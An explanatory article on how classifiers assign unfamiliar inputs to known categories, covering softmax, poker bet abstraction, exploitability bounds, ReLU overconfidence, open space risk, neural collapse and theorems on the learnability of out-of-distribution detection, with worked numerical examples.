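# How AI systems sort unfamiliar inputs into known categories, and how this can be exploited

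## Fixed categories and unfamiliar inputs

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one category on a list. For example, it may assign a photograph to a species, an email to spam or not spam, or a scanned mark to a digit. Its designers usually choose the list first, and the program then learns from labelled examples how to assign inputs. Some inputs it later receives belong to no category on the list. Researchers have studied this problem in image recognition, poker programs, language models and driverless cars. The system often treats an unfamiliar input as a known one that resembles it, and someone else who chooses the input can sometimes exploit this.

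MNIST is a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. In *Probing Predictions on OOD Images via Nearest Categories*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) removed every 9 from the training images and trained a neural network on the digits 0 to 8. The network correctly classified 99.6% of new images of those digits. When shown 9s, it labeled every one as a digit from 0 to 8, because it had no option for "9" or "something else".

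### From scores to a forced answer

For each category on its list, a network of this kind computes a score, which can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. With three categories and scores z₁, z₂ and z₃, the probability of the first category is

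p₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

and a longer list only adds terms to the sum. Suppose the three categories are the digits 4, 7 and 3, and an image scores 2, 1 and 0 on them. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67 for a 4, 0.24 for a 7 and 0.09 for a 3. The program outputs the category with the highest probability, and that probability is its *confidence*. The image counts as a 4, with confidence 0.67.

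An image that fits none of the three digits might score −3, −4 and −5. The exponentials are tiny (0.050, 0.018 and 0.007), but so is their sum, so the division gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 again. The results depend only on the differences between the scores. Wider gaps raise the confidence (scores of 4, 2 and 0 give 0.87), but the confidence doesn't show whether the scores were all high or all low, which is the information one would want about an unfamiliar input.

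A *closed label set* is a fixed list of possible answers with no option for "none of these". Softmax over such a list divides all the probability among the known categories. The highest probability is therefore at least one divided by the number of categories, which is one ninth for the network without nines, and one category always scores highest unless there is an exact tie. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) give the example of a photograph of rocks that a network labelled as a baseball. They attributed much of the problem to softmax and proposed a different final layer that does not require the probabilities of the known categories to sum to one, which leaves room for "unknown".

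Bendale and Boult found that checking for low confidence, without adding a new layer, catches only a small fraction of unknown inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains why with a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. The classifier learns whatever features separate cats from dogs. If an airplane happens to have some of those features, the classifier may label it with high confidence, although an airplane looks like neither animal. Li and colleagues also found that adding an "anything else" category helps only when the training examples for that category resemble the unfamiliar inputs that arrive later.

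A language model produces free text, so it has no fixed list of categories by default, but developers often impose one. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* documents a feature that makes a model's answer follow a format the developer chooses, which can include a field with a fixed set of permitted values. It warns that the model will always try to fit the format, which can lead to invented content when the input is unrelated to it. It suggests that developers specify in their instructions what the model should return in that case, such as empty fields.

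### Unfamiliar to what?

An *out-of-distribution input* is an input of a kind that a system's training data, or its model of the task, did not cover. The term is relative to the system, so a nine is out-of-distribution for the network described above but not for one whose training data included nines. For agents that learn by trial and error, the mismatch can arise without an unfamiliar object. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists changes in the starting situation, the observations, the effects of the agent's actions and the reward as possible sources.

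When a training set is very large, researchers have to estimate what it covers. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle both images and text, compared a set of test-style images with the training data of open-source models. It concluded, at 95% confidence, that the overlap was no more than 5% for at least 90% of those models. This is good evidence that the material is unfamiliar to most such models, but any one of them could be an exception.

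Authors also disagree about how broadly to use the term. Some reserve it for classes that were absent from training, while others, as *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes, also count changes of style or context. A typewritten 4 is new to a network that learned from handwriting, but it is still a 4, so the nearest known digit is the right answer. This change in appearance is usually called *covariate shift*. The appearance of a new class, such as a 9 shown to a network with no category for nines, is usually called *semantic shift*, and any known category the network picks will be wrong. The tendency to fall back on the nearest known category is therefore not a defect in itself, because it also lets a system cope with bad handwriting.

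An input can be ambiguous without being unfamiliar. A scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 7 may produce low confidence, but it is in-distribution if the training data contained plenty of such scrawls. Li and colleagues emphasize this distinction because many methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs actually measure how unsure the network is about which known label to choose.

*Rejection* means declining to assign any known category, and is usually called *abstention* in language models. A *detector* scores how unfamiliar an input is so that the system can decide whether to reject it. Rejection is useful only if it is selective. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) requires a system to reject unfamiliar inputs while staying accurate on familiar ones. Without the second requirement, a program that rejected everything would pass.

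### Where the rule sits

A *nearest-category rule* is any rule, written or learned, that treats an unfamiliar input as a member of the known category it most resembles. In some systems the rule is written in the code, in some it is built into a comparison of distances, and in others it is only a pattern in behaviour. What an outsider can know about the rule depends heavily on its form.

Poker programs sort unfamiliar bets into fixed categories using a rule written in their code. In no-limit poker a player may bet almost any amount, which makes the game enormous, so programmers build an *abstraction*, a smaller version with fewer states or actions, and compute a strategy for that. Suppose the abstraction contains bets of half the pot and the whole pot, and an opponent bets 0.7 of the pot. The bet is 0.2 from the first and 0.3 from the second, so a program that rounds to the closest bet will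 respond as if the opponent had bet half the pot. *Probabilistic state translation in extensive games with large action sets* (Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron, 2009) describes this kind of rounding as the most popular method at the time. Anyone who has the source code can see how the program measures closeness and work out in advance which category a bet will fall into.

Other systems compare *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that a network learns to use to represent its inputs. A program can measure the similarity of two inputs as the distance between their embeddings. A face-recognition program can store one embedding for each known person and return the name that belongs to the closest one. The program certainly returns the closest entry, but it is much less certain what that closeness means in terms of actual faces, because the network learned its embeddings for whatever task it was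 trained on. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The dogs' embeddings overlapped heavily with the cats', since nothing in training had required the network to tell the two apart.

An ordinary neural classifier computes a score for each category and picks the highest. It has no rounding step and no stored examples to compare with, so whether it treats unfamiliar inputs like their nearest neighbours has to be measured. Yang and colleagues tested a network trained on every digit except nine. For each nine, they found the training image closest to it in pixel values and checked whether the network gave the nine that image's label. It did so for 57.7% of the nines. Guessing among the other nine digits would have produced agreement about 11% of the time, so resemblance plainly matters. But for about 42% of the nines, the nearest-category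 rule would have predicted the network's answer incorrectly. Language models are in a similar position, but the distance between two problems stated in words is harder to define than the distance between two images.

### Nearness, error and profit

Three questions about such systems are easy to confuse: whether the system maps an unfamiliar input to a known category, whether that category is the nearest one and by which measure, and whether an opponent can exploit the mapping.

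A classifier with a fixed set of labels must assign every input to one of them, so no experiment is needed to show that it maps unfamiliar inputs to known categories. That leaves open whether it picks the nearest category and whether someone can exploit the result. Which category is nearest depends on how distance is measured. Yang and colleagues used distance in pixels and, separately, distance in an embedding, without claiming that either captures what people mean by similarity. Exploiting a classifier does not require the assigned category to be near the input. Bendale and Boult show a photograph of a hammerhead shark that a network labeled a scuba diver after almost invisible changes to the pixels, though to the eye it still looks far more like a hammerhead. The changes worked because the network did not go by visible resemblance.

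An error becomes exploitable when someone can choose the input, predict the response, and gain from the difference between that response and the right one. Suppose a machine in a sorting office reads nines as fours, so some letters go to the wrong house. The number of misdelivered letters depends on how many nines people happen to write. Now suppose a bank uses the same machine to read payment slips. A customer who owes 900 writes 900, the machine deducts 400, and the customer is 500 better off. Once he notices, he can arrange for his bills to contain as many nines as possible.

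This affects what one ought to measure, because an error rate is an average over inputs as they normally arrive, whereas an opponent will look for the worst of them. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) illustrates worst-case reasoning with a choice between two chess moves. One wins a pawn whatever the reply. The other wins a rook against almost every reply but loses a queen against one. If "almost every" means 19 replies out of 20, and a pawn, rook and queen have their conventional values of 1, 5 and 9, the risky move is worth 4.3 on average against an opponent who replies at random, while the safe one is worth only 1. But the risky move loses 9 if the opponent finds the right reply.

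*Exploitability* is how much a strategy loses, compared with perfect play, to the opponent best suited to beat it. It is easiest to define in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Perfect play exists in such games, and as Schmid explains, a player who follows it and alternates seats cannot lose on average against anyone. Perfect play therefore has zero exploitability. Schnizlein and colleagues applied the idea to the rounding of bets and found that it can produce "a very exploitable player", and that choosing at random among similar bets reduces the damage significantly. Image classifiers have no equivalent zero point, because the task of labelling pictures doesn't define what anyone gains or loses from a wrong label.

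### What each kind of evidence can establish

Yang and colleagues proved that, for some arrangements of data, giving unfamiliar points the label of their nearest neighbour takes far fewer training examples than detecting that the points are unfamiliar. Only measurement can show whether photographs are arranged this way.

Experiments measure how often something happens in particular systems, and a careful design can isolate a cause. *One Model, Many Behaviors* compared 56 networks that had the same architecture and training images but different training methods, and ran 21 detectors on each. Differences in how well a given detector worked could therefore plausibly come from the training method, but the results cover only one architecture.

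In a small enough game, a computer can find the best reply to a fixed strategy in every possible situation, and so calculate exactly how exploitable that strategy is. But the result applies only to the small game, and the full-sized game may behave differently.

Contests test full-sized systems against real opponents, but the results are noisy. Schmid notes that competitions between poker programs have often required millions of data points, far more than anyone can ask of human players. A win also shows only that the program beat the opponents it faced, and a different opponent might have found a weakness they missed.

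Incident records come from systems in actual use, so they can establish that a failure happens outside the laboratory and sometimes what harm it caused. They seldom yield a failure rate, because they rarely include the similar inputs that the system handled correctly. A record that a vehicle misread an object also does not by itself show whether the software assigned the object to the nearest known category or failed in some other way.

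## What can be proved about categories far from the training data

Suppose a courier charges 2, 5 and 8 euros for parcels of 2, 5 and 8 kilograms, and the clerk rounds every other weight to the nearest of the three. Any parcel from 3.5 to 6.5 kilograms then costs 5 euros to send. If carrying a parcel costs the courier 1 euro per kilogram, and the weights in that range are evenly spread, the errors cancel and the courier breaks even. But a merchant who ships small goods can repack them so that every parcel weighs 6.4 kilograms, and the courier then loses 1.40 euros on each.

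The same reasoning applies whenever a rule gives one response to a whole set of inputs. Write S for the set, r for the response, and u(x, r) for what an opponent gains at the system's expense by sending input x and receiving response r. The *merging argument* is that an opponent who can send anything in S will send whichever x makes u(x, r) largest. As with any exploitable error, the opponent must be able to choose the input and predict the response. A sender whose only item is a 5-kilogram anvil, for example, cannot repack it. The response must also stay the same across S. If a clerk weighs heavy-looking parcels and charges for their exact weight, the profit disappears. The payoffs must also differ within S. If every parcel in the band cost the courier the same to carry, repacking would gain nothing.

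The size of those differences also limits the damage. Suppose the designer chose r because it is the best response to one typical member of S, which we can call x₀ (the 5-kilogram parcel). A system that could tell all the inputs apart would hold the opponent to some value V. That value is at least u(x₀, r), because the opponent could always send x₀, and r is already the best response to it. So

loss from merging = max u(x, r) − V ≤ max u(x, r) − u(x₀, r)

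where the maximum runs over the inputs in S. With exact prices the merchant would gain nothing, so V is 0. The 5-kilogram parcel also yields him 0, and the 6.5-kilogram parcel yields 1.50, which is therefore the most that rounding can cost the courier per parcel in this band. The bound depends only on payoffs. A system can merge two inputs that look nothing alike at no cost if they are worth the same to the opponent, and it can lose heavily by merging two that look almost identical.

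### Choosing which actions to include

The courier responds once, to a parcel he can see. The short derivation above is not enough for a game with several moves and hidden information, because an opponent's action also affects what both sides can do later. Kroer and Sandholm (2015), in *Discretization of Continuous Action Spaces in Extensive-Form Games*, proved a bound for many such games. They start with a game in which a player may choose any number in an interval, such as the size of a bid. They keep a finite set of those numbers and compute a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone) of the smaller game. In the full game, each player treats any number outside the set as the number in the set to which it maps.

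Kroer and Sandholm showed that no player can gain more than a certain amount, ε, by deviating from the resulting strategies. If the mapping leaves the probabilities of chance events unchanged, ε is twice the payoff error. The payoff error is the difference between what a player receives after the actual action and after the included one, when the rest of the game goes the same way. This difference is averaged over chance events, assuming the players make the choices that maximize it. If the mapping also changes the probabilities of chance events, the bound has further terms.

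To connect this with distance, suppose that changing the action by one unit changes any payoff by at most L (a property called Lipschitz continuity). With k evenly spaced points on an interval of width W, every action is within W/(2k) of its nearest point. The payoff error is therefore at most LW/(2k), and ε is at most LW/k. For bids from 0 to 100 with L equal to 1, five points at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 put every bid within 10 of an included one, so the bound is 20. With ten evenly spaced points, the bound is 10. Kroer and Sandholm proved that even spacing gives the lowest bound under this assumption, since any other arrangement of five points leaves some bid more than 10 away from the point it maps to.

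Adding actions to an abstraction lowers the upper bound on the loss, but the loss itself can still rise. Kroer and Sandholm note that in some games, the best equilibrium from a finer abstraction is more exploitable in the full game than the worst equilibrium from a coarser one.

Their theorem also requires the game to continue in the same form whichever number the player chooses, and no-limit poker does not meet this condition. For example, suppose a player with 2.5 chips may bet between 1 and 2. If she bets 1, her opponent can raise by 1 and she can still call. If she bets 2, she has only half a chip left and cannot call such a raise. Adding dummy actions could make the two cases match, but Kroer and Sandholm could not determine how that would affect the bound. The poker programs they describe space their bets unevenly. One used bets of 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5, 2 and 5 times the pot, as well as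 a bet of all the player's chips, which is about 133 times the pot at the start of betting.

The designers of such a program know the full range of possible actions and can place points throughout it, whereas a classifier's training examples cover only part of the range of possible inputs. There may be no limit to how far an input can be from the nearest example.

### Confidence that grows with distance

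*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a very common kind of neural network can be nearly certain about the category of inputs far from its training data. A ReLU network alternates weighted sums with the *ReLU*, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. For almost any input, multiplying all its numbers by a large enough factor brings the network's confidence in some category as close to 1 as one likes.

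A network with a single input is enough to see why. Suppose it sorts fish by length, x, in centimeters, and its training data contained perch of 8 to 12 cm and trout of 16 to 20 cm. It first computes two intermediate values:

h₁ = max(0, x − 10) and h₂ = max(0, x − 20)

The perch score is always 2. In Network 1 the trout score is 0.4h₁ − 0.3h₂, and in Network 2 it is 0.4h₁ − 0.5h₂. Since h₂ is zero for every fish up to 20 cm, the two networks give identical answers on all the training data. Both switch from perch to trout at 15 cm. Softmax then gives the following labels and confidences, including for a one-meter pike, which is neither species:

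| Length | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | perch, 0.88 | perch, 0.88 |
| 20 cm | trout, 0.88 | trout, 0.88 |
| 40 cm | trout, 0.98 | tie, 0.50 |
| 100 cm | trout, 0.99995 | perch, 0.998 |

Beyond 20 cm, each score follows a straight line. In Network 1, the trout score rises by 0.1 per centimeter while the perch score stays flat, so the gap between them grows without limit. Softmax depends only on that gap, so the confidence in trout approaches 1. In Network 2, the trout score falls by 0.1 per centimeter, so the perch score eventually exceeds it by a margin that also grows without limit.

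Larger networks behave the same way. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. An input that moves outward from the origin in a straight line eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, each score changes at a constant rate, and the lead of the category whose score rises fastest grows without limit.

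The theorem is about misplaced confidence and does not identify which category a network will choose. Network 1 gives the pike the label of the nearest training examples, while Network 2 gives it the label of the fish least like it in length. Nothing in the training data favors one over the other, so the theorem does not prove that networks follow a nearest-category rule.

The theorem assumes that, within a region, no two categories have scores that change at exactly the same rate in every direction. The fish networks violate this below 10 cm, where both scores are flat, so the confidence stays at 0.88 for any smaller number. Hein and colleagues consider such ties hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. The theorem also assumes that inputs can grow without limit, which is a more serious restriction. Pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not directly apply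 to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. It applies more naturally to measurements with no fixed maximum, such as sums of money.

Where the theorem applies, the usual precautions do little. Dividing all the scores by a constant before softmax is a common way to moderate confidence, but a gap between scores that grows without limit still does so after division. Rejecting low-confidence inputs fails too, because these inputs have high confidence. Hein and colleagues also trained networks to have low confidence on noise images, which reduced confidence on unrelated images as well. This remedy is possible because images occupy a limited range. If inputs could be arbitrarily large, the theorem would still apply to a ReLU network trained this way.

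Radial basis function networks behave differently. Each training example adds a bump to the scores, and the bump fades with distance from that example. Far from all the examples, every score is close to zero, so the probabilities are nearly equal. Hein and colleagues gave a formula for the distance required, which depends on the width of the bumps and the weights the network assigns to them. Suppose there are ten categories, the width parameter γ is 1, and the weights for any two categories differ by at most 10 in total. Then any input more than about 2.2 units from every training example receives probabilities between 0.09 and 0.11. The network still has to name a category, but its low confidence can serve as a warning.

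### How much empty space a category claims

Confidence is only one way to describe what happens far from the data. Another is to measure how much unexplored territory a classifier assigns to a known category. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, use the term *open space* for the region far from any known example, where there is no good basis for assigning a label. They then define *open space risk* for a category as a ratio:

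open space risk = volume of open space labeled as the category / total volume labeled as the category

Both volumes are measured inside a large ball that contains the training examples, because the total would otherwise often be infinite.

Network 1 labels every fish longer than 15 cm a trout. If "near" means within 2 cm of a training trout, the near region ends at 22 cm. Up to a length of 100 cm, the trout category covers 85 cm, 78 of them open space, so the risk is about 0.92. Up to 10 meters, the risk is above 0.99. A rule that accepted trout only between 15 and 24 cm would have a risk of 2/9, or about 0.22, at either scale.

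Scheirer and colleagues developed the idea for support vector machines, classifiers that in their basic form separate two classes with a flat boundary. In a dog classifier, everything on one side counts as a dog, however far it lies from any dog in the training data. They added a second boundary parallel to the first, so that only inputs between the two count as dogs. This excludes a great deal of open space, but the region between the boundaries still extends forever in the directions parallel to them. They set the boundaries by minimizing open space risk plus a weighted measure of errors on the training data, which keeps the classifier from rejecting everything.

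The measure is partly arbitrary, since someone must decide what counts as far and how large the ball should be. Scheirer and colleagues present their formula as only one possibility. The measure also isn't an error rate, because a large open space does no harm if no inputs come from it, and a small one may be enough for an opponent. The merging argument is the better guide when an opponent can choose the input, since he needs only one useful input in the accepted region, whatever the region's volume.

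Later researchers found methods that provably limit the risk from unknown classes. Boult and colleagues reviewed them in *Learning and the Unknown* (2019) and judged the available techniques still insufficient, especially for deep networks. A limit on open space can apply only in the space where the program measures distance, which for a deep network is often the space of embeddings. Li and colleagues' network placed the embeddings of dogs among those of cats, so a limit on distant embeddings would not have excluded the dogs.

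### Neural collapse and the nearest center

One line of research finds a nearest-category rule in ordinary classifiers. Engineers often keep training a network after it labels every training image correctly, because further training can still increase its confidence in the right answers. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied this late stage by training 480 networks, using three architectures and seven standard image collections.

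Papyan and colleagues found a pattern they called *neural collapse*. The embeddings of training images from the same class gradually converge on their average, the class center. The centers spread out until they are equally far from their common midpoint and equally far from one another. With three classes they form an equilateral triangle, and with four a regular tetrahedron. The network computes each class's score with a list of weights, and these weights come to point in the same direction as the class's center. The network also comes to choose the class whose center is nearest.

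They also proved that the nearest-center rule follows from the rest of the pattern, given a final layer that is optimal for the collapsed embeddings. Measure everything from the midpoint, and write h for an input's embedding and m for a class center. After collapse, the score of a class is proportional to h·m, the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. The squared distance between h and m is

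|h − m|² = |h|² − 2(h·m) + |m|²

The term |h|² is the same for every class because it doesn't involve m, and |m|² is the same because the centers are equally far from the midpoint. Only h·m varies, so the class with the highest score also has the nearest center.

Suppose three centers lie at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and an input has the embedding (3, 1). Its scores are 3.00, −0.63 and −2.37, and its squared distances from the centers are about 5.0, 12.3 and 15.7, so the first class has both the highest score and the nearest center. The embedding is farther from that center than the centers are from each other, so it hardly looks like a typical member of any class, yet the classifier assigns it to the first class with a confidence of 0.97. At (30, 10) the classifier still chooses the first class, with a confidence almost indistinguishable from 1.

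The algebra places no condition on h, so a completely collapsed network would give every input the label of the nearest class center, even an image of a kind absent from training. But Papyan and colleagues compared networks with the nearest-center rule only on test images from the training classes, where disagreement fell toward zero as training continued. Real networks approach complete collapse without reaching it. If the weights point slightly away from the centers, the network's boundaries tilt slightly away from those of the nearest-center rule, and the gap between them widens farther out. Unfamiliar inputs could fall in that gap much more often than familiar ones.

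The result also does not establish which center an unfamiliar input will be near. Images can have similar embeddings without looking alike, so a network could follow the nearest-center rule perfectly and still give labels that seem arbitrary to someone comparing the images.

Neural collapse may not extend to new inputs, even those from familiar classes. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the embeddings of test images failed to collapse in a standard network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It also describes several settings in which more collapse on the training data went with worse performance on test data or on new tasks. The nearest-center rule can still hold when embeddings are scattered well away from the centers, but the scatter gives less reason to expect that new inputs will lie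 either on a center or clearly apart from all of them. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still describes neural collapse as an empirical phenomenon that depends on conditions including the size of the network, the training objective and the course of optimization. Anyone relying on it in a particular network therefore has to check that it has occurred there.

### When a system can learn to recognize the unfamiliar

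One remedy for the problems caused by forced labels is to learn to recognize unfamiliar inputs and reject them. Fang, Li and colleagues studied when this is possible in principle in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), and set out the theorems at greater length in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). The learner sees examples only of the known classes, and must produce a rule that classifies familiar inputs correctly and flags the rest. Detection is *learnable* if there is a single learning method whose rule's error approaches the lowest that any available rule could achieve as the number of examples grows, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

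Overlap between the two distributions can make this impossible. Suppose trout are evenly spread between 15 and 25 cm and young pike between 23 and 33 cm, and the detector sees only length. A fifth of each species falls between 23 and 25 cm, where length can't distinguish them. If one fish in ten is a pike, the best rule accepts that band as trout and misclassifies 2% of all fish, whereas rejecting it would misclassify 18%. If nine in ten are pike, the figures swap and the best rule rejects the band. The training set contains only trout, so however large it is, it holds no information about how common pike are.

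Fang and colleagues state this as a condition that must hold for detection to be learnable. The lowest possible error on the mixture must equal the weighted average of the lowest possible errors on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, each taken separately. Accepting everything makes no errors on trout, and rejecting everything makes none on pike, so the average is zero. If the two overlap, no single rule achieves zero error on both, and the condition fails. Since some pairs of distributions overlap, detection is not learnable across all possible pairs, whatever non-trivial set of rules the learner may choose from.

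Fang and colleagues proved a second impossibility theorem, which shows that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. It covers any set of rules with finite *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexibly the rules can divide up data, provided that every input is rejected by some rule and at least one rule accepts infinitely many inputs. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension is normally enough for learning. For rules computed by standard fully connected networks, they found that detection in this setting is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that requirement, but this has little practical benefit because a 28-by-28 image with 256 shades of gray can take about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ forms.

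These results concern learners that must cope with any unfamiliar distribution. Fang and colleagues obtained a positive result for a more restricted problem. If there are finitely many possible familiar distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a *compatibility* condition holds. For each familiar distribution, a single rule must come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error both on familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it. They conclude that detection is learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones differ clearly from the familiar ones in both subject and style, and that a single detector should not be expected to work everywhere.

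Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish uniform learning, where a number of examples known in advance suffices for every distribution, from non-uniform learning, where a finite number always suffices but some distributions may need more than others. Even non-uniform learning, the weaker requirement, is impossible when the only assumption is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never coincide. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that no learning method can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) in every such case, where α is the proportion of unfamiliar inputs. If half the inputs are unfamiliar, this bound is 25%.

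They also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension would suffice whenever some available rule is perfect. Each rule in their counterexample accepts all but one of the numbers from 0 to 1. The set of rules is about as simple as possible, with a VC dimension of 1, but no finite sample of accepted numbers is enough to identify the excluded one.

A learner can detect unfamiliar inputs if it knows that they all lie more than some distance τ from every familiar one. It accepts only the points within τ of a training example. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as examples accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri showed that this gives non-uniform learning, and uniform learning if the familiar region also has a known maximum size. The practical difficulty is the number of examples needed. With τ equal to 5, one example in each of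 20 segments is enough to cover a line 100 units long, but the number of such cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and a small image has hundreds of dimensions.

Garov and Chaudhuri found that some weaker assumptions also suffice. The learner does not need a gap if the density of either distribution is known to change only gradually, since few inputs can then lie near the border between the two. In two or more dimensions, knowing only that the familiar region is convex (has no holes or dents) is not enough. For example, if nearly all familiar inputs lie on the rim of a disc, a polygon drawn through any number of them still misses almost all the others.

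Detectors often do reasonably well on standard tests despite the impossibility theorems. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that the test data may have convenient properties, such as a gap, and that the detectors may be facing average cases, while the theorems concern the worst case. Both explanations are weaker when an opponent chooses the input. An opponent who knows that a system accepts everything within τ of a training example will look for an input within that distance that serves their purpose. The guarantee does not cover such an input, because it holds only if none exists.

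## Which label an unfamiliar image receives

Neither the confidence theorem nor neural collapse settles which label an unfamiliar image will get in practice, so researchers have had to measure it. The test that Yang and colleagues ran with nines was one of many in which they left a class out of training and then showed it to the network. They call their measure *nearest category generalization*:

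agreement = unseen images given the label of their nearest training image / all unseen images

They did this with four collections. They left out each MNIST digit in turn. They also left out three classes, one at a time, from each of CIFAR10, CIFAR100 (a similar collection sorted into 20 broad classes) and a set of 100 classes of web photographs from ImageNet.

Yang and colleagues measured distance in two ways. Pixel distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between two images' pixel values. Two photographs can be close by this measure because both have a dark shape on a pale background, whatever the shape is. For feature distance, they trained a separate network on the known classes, converted every image to that network's embedding, and trained a classifier on the embeddings instead of the photographs. The pixel and feature results therefore come from different classifiers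 as well as different distance measures.

They also compared ordinary training with *robust training*, which is meant to stop small alterations to an image from changing its label. One method, TRADES, minimizes

error on x + β × (largest change in the network's output within distance r of x)

for each training image x, where β sets the weight of the second term. TRADES(2) uses a radius r of 2. The table gives the average agreement across the left-out classes. Chance is one divided by the number of remaining labels.

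| Collection | Chance | Pixels, ordinary | Pixels, TRADES(2) | Features, ordinary | Features, TRADES(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR100 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

All 80 models that Yang and colleagues tested gave unseen images the label of the closest training image significantly more often than chance. But in CIFAR10 pixel space, the ordinary networks still gave a different label 76% of the time, and the robust networks 66% of the time.

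Chance agreement, about 11%, is also a weak baseline. Suppose a network labels 70% of nines as fours, and a four is the nearest training image for 70% of nines. Even if the network's answer for each nine were unrelated to that nine's nearest neighbor, the two labels would agree for at least 49% of nines. Agreement well above 11% is therefore good evidence that nines as a group resemble fours, but weaker evidence that the network labels each nine according to the training image it most resembles.

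Agreement varied widely between classes. With ordinary training and pixel distance, it was 76% when the missing digit was 4 and 27% when it was 1. On CIFAR10 it was about 36% for airplanes, 22% for deer and 14.5%, barely above chance, for trucks. Yang and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, such as the visual similarity of fours and nines, but have no clear explanation.

### Why agreement is higher for embeddings

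The network that produces the embeddings has already learned to separate the known classes. If it separates them well, the embeddings of each class form a cluster, and a classifier trained on them will usually draw its boundaries between the clusters. An unseen image then tends to receive the label of the cluster its embedding lands in or near.

Yang and colleagues' figures mostly fit this account. They recorded how often the nearest training embedding had the right label for new images of known classes, which indicates how cleanly the embeddings separate those classes. The rate was about 88% on CIFAR10, 72% on CIFAR100 and 14% on the ImageNet classes, and agreement on unseen classes falls in the same order (0.82, 0.66 and 0.12). MNIST is an exception, with a rate of 99% on familiar digits but agreement of only 0.50 on unseen ones.

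High agreement in feature space is useful only to someone who can compute the embeddings, and a class can have it without high agreement in pixels. Of the three CIFAR10 classes, trucks had the lowest agreement in pixels but the highest in embeddings, at 84%.

### Why the training radius does not explain the effect

Robust training raised pixel agreement in almost every comparison. This may be because TRADES(2) makes the network give the same label to everything within a distance of 2 from a training image, and because unseen images fall inside that distance.

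Unfamiliar images are much farther than a distance of 2 from the training images. A CIFAR10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and changing each by 0.036 moves the image by a distance of 2. Even ordinary test images from familiar classes were 9.2 from the nearest training image on average.

Yang and colleagues also checked how far the protection extended. For a sample of training images, they used several attack programs to find the smallest alteration that changed each image's label. Then they counted how many unseen images differed from their nearest training image by less than that alteration. For 186 of 190 models, fewer than 2% of the unseen images were that close. The attacks may have missed smaller alterations, in which case the true share is lower. These images are too few to account for a rise in agreement from 24% to 34%.

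Robust training must therefore change the network's outputs for inputs that its penalty never covers. A robust network may keep the same label when an image moves far toward real photographs, yet change it after a small move in a direction chosen by an attacker. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the way such networks generalize, but don't identify a mechanism. Robust training with TRADES(2) also reduced accuracy on the known classes from 90% to 72% when airplanes were left out of CIFAR10.

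Models may often give unfamiliar inputs the nearest label because doing so is easier to learn than recognizing that an input is unfamiliar. Yang and colleagues prove that it can be easier, using an example with numbers on a line. Positive examples usually lie between 1 and 2 and occasionally between 3 and 4, and negative examples are their mirror image. The unfamiliar inputs lie between 5 and 6 and between −6 and −5. A learner that has seen a few examples of each sign can place a boundary near zero, which gives every unfamiliar number its nearest label. To reject 5.5 while accepting 3.5, it must also have seen the rare examples. If only one example in 1,000 is rare, that takes a thousand or more examples.

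### Drift towards a constant answer

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) describes a different pattern, in which a network's outputs tend to move towards a single fixed answer as inputs become less like the training data, regardless of what the inputs resemble. That answer is often close to the *optimal constant solution*, the best answer a network could give if it had to ignore its input.

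What counts as best depends on the loss, the penalty that training minimizes. Classifiers usually pay −ln p, where p is the probability they gave to the correct label. Suppose 70% of the training fish are perch and 30% are trout. A network that always assigned probability p to perch would have an average loss of

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.7. The loss there is 0.61, compared with 1.39 for a network that always gave perch 0.99. The optimal constant solution for such a classifier is therefore the mix of labels in its training data, which is usually a low-confidence answer.

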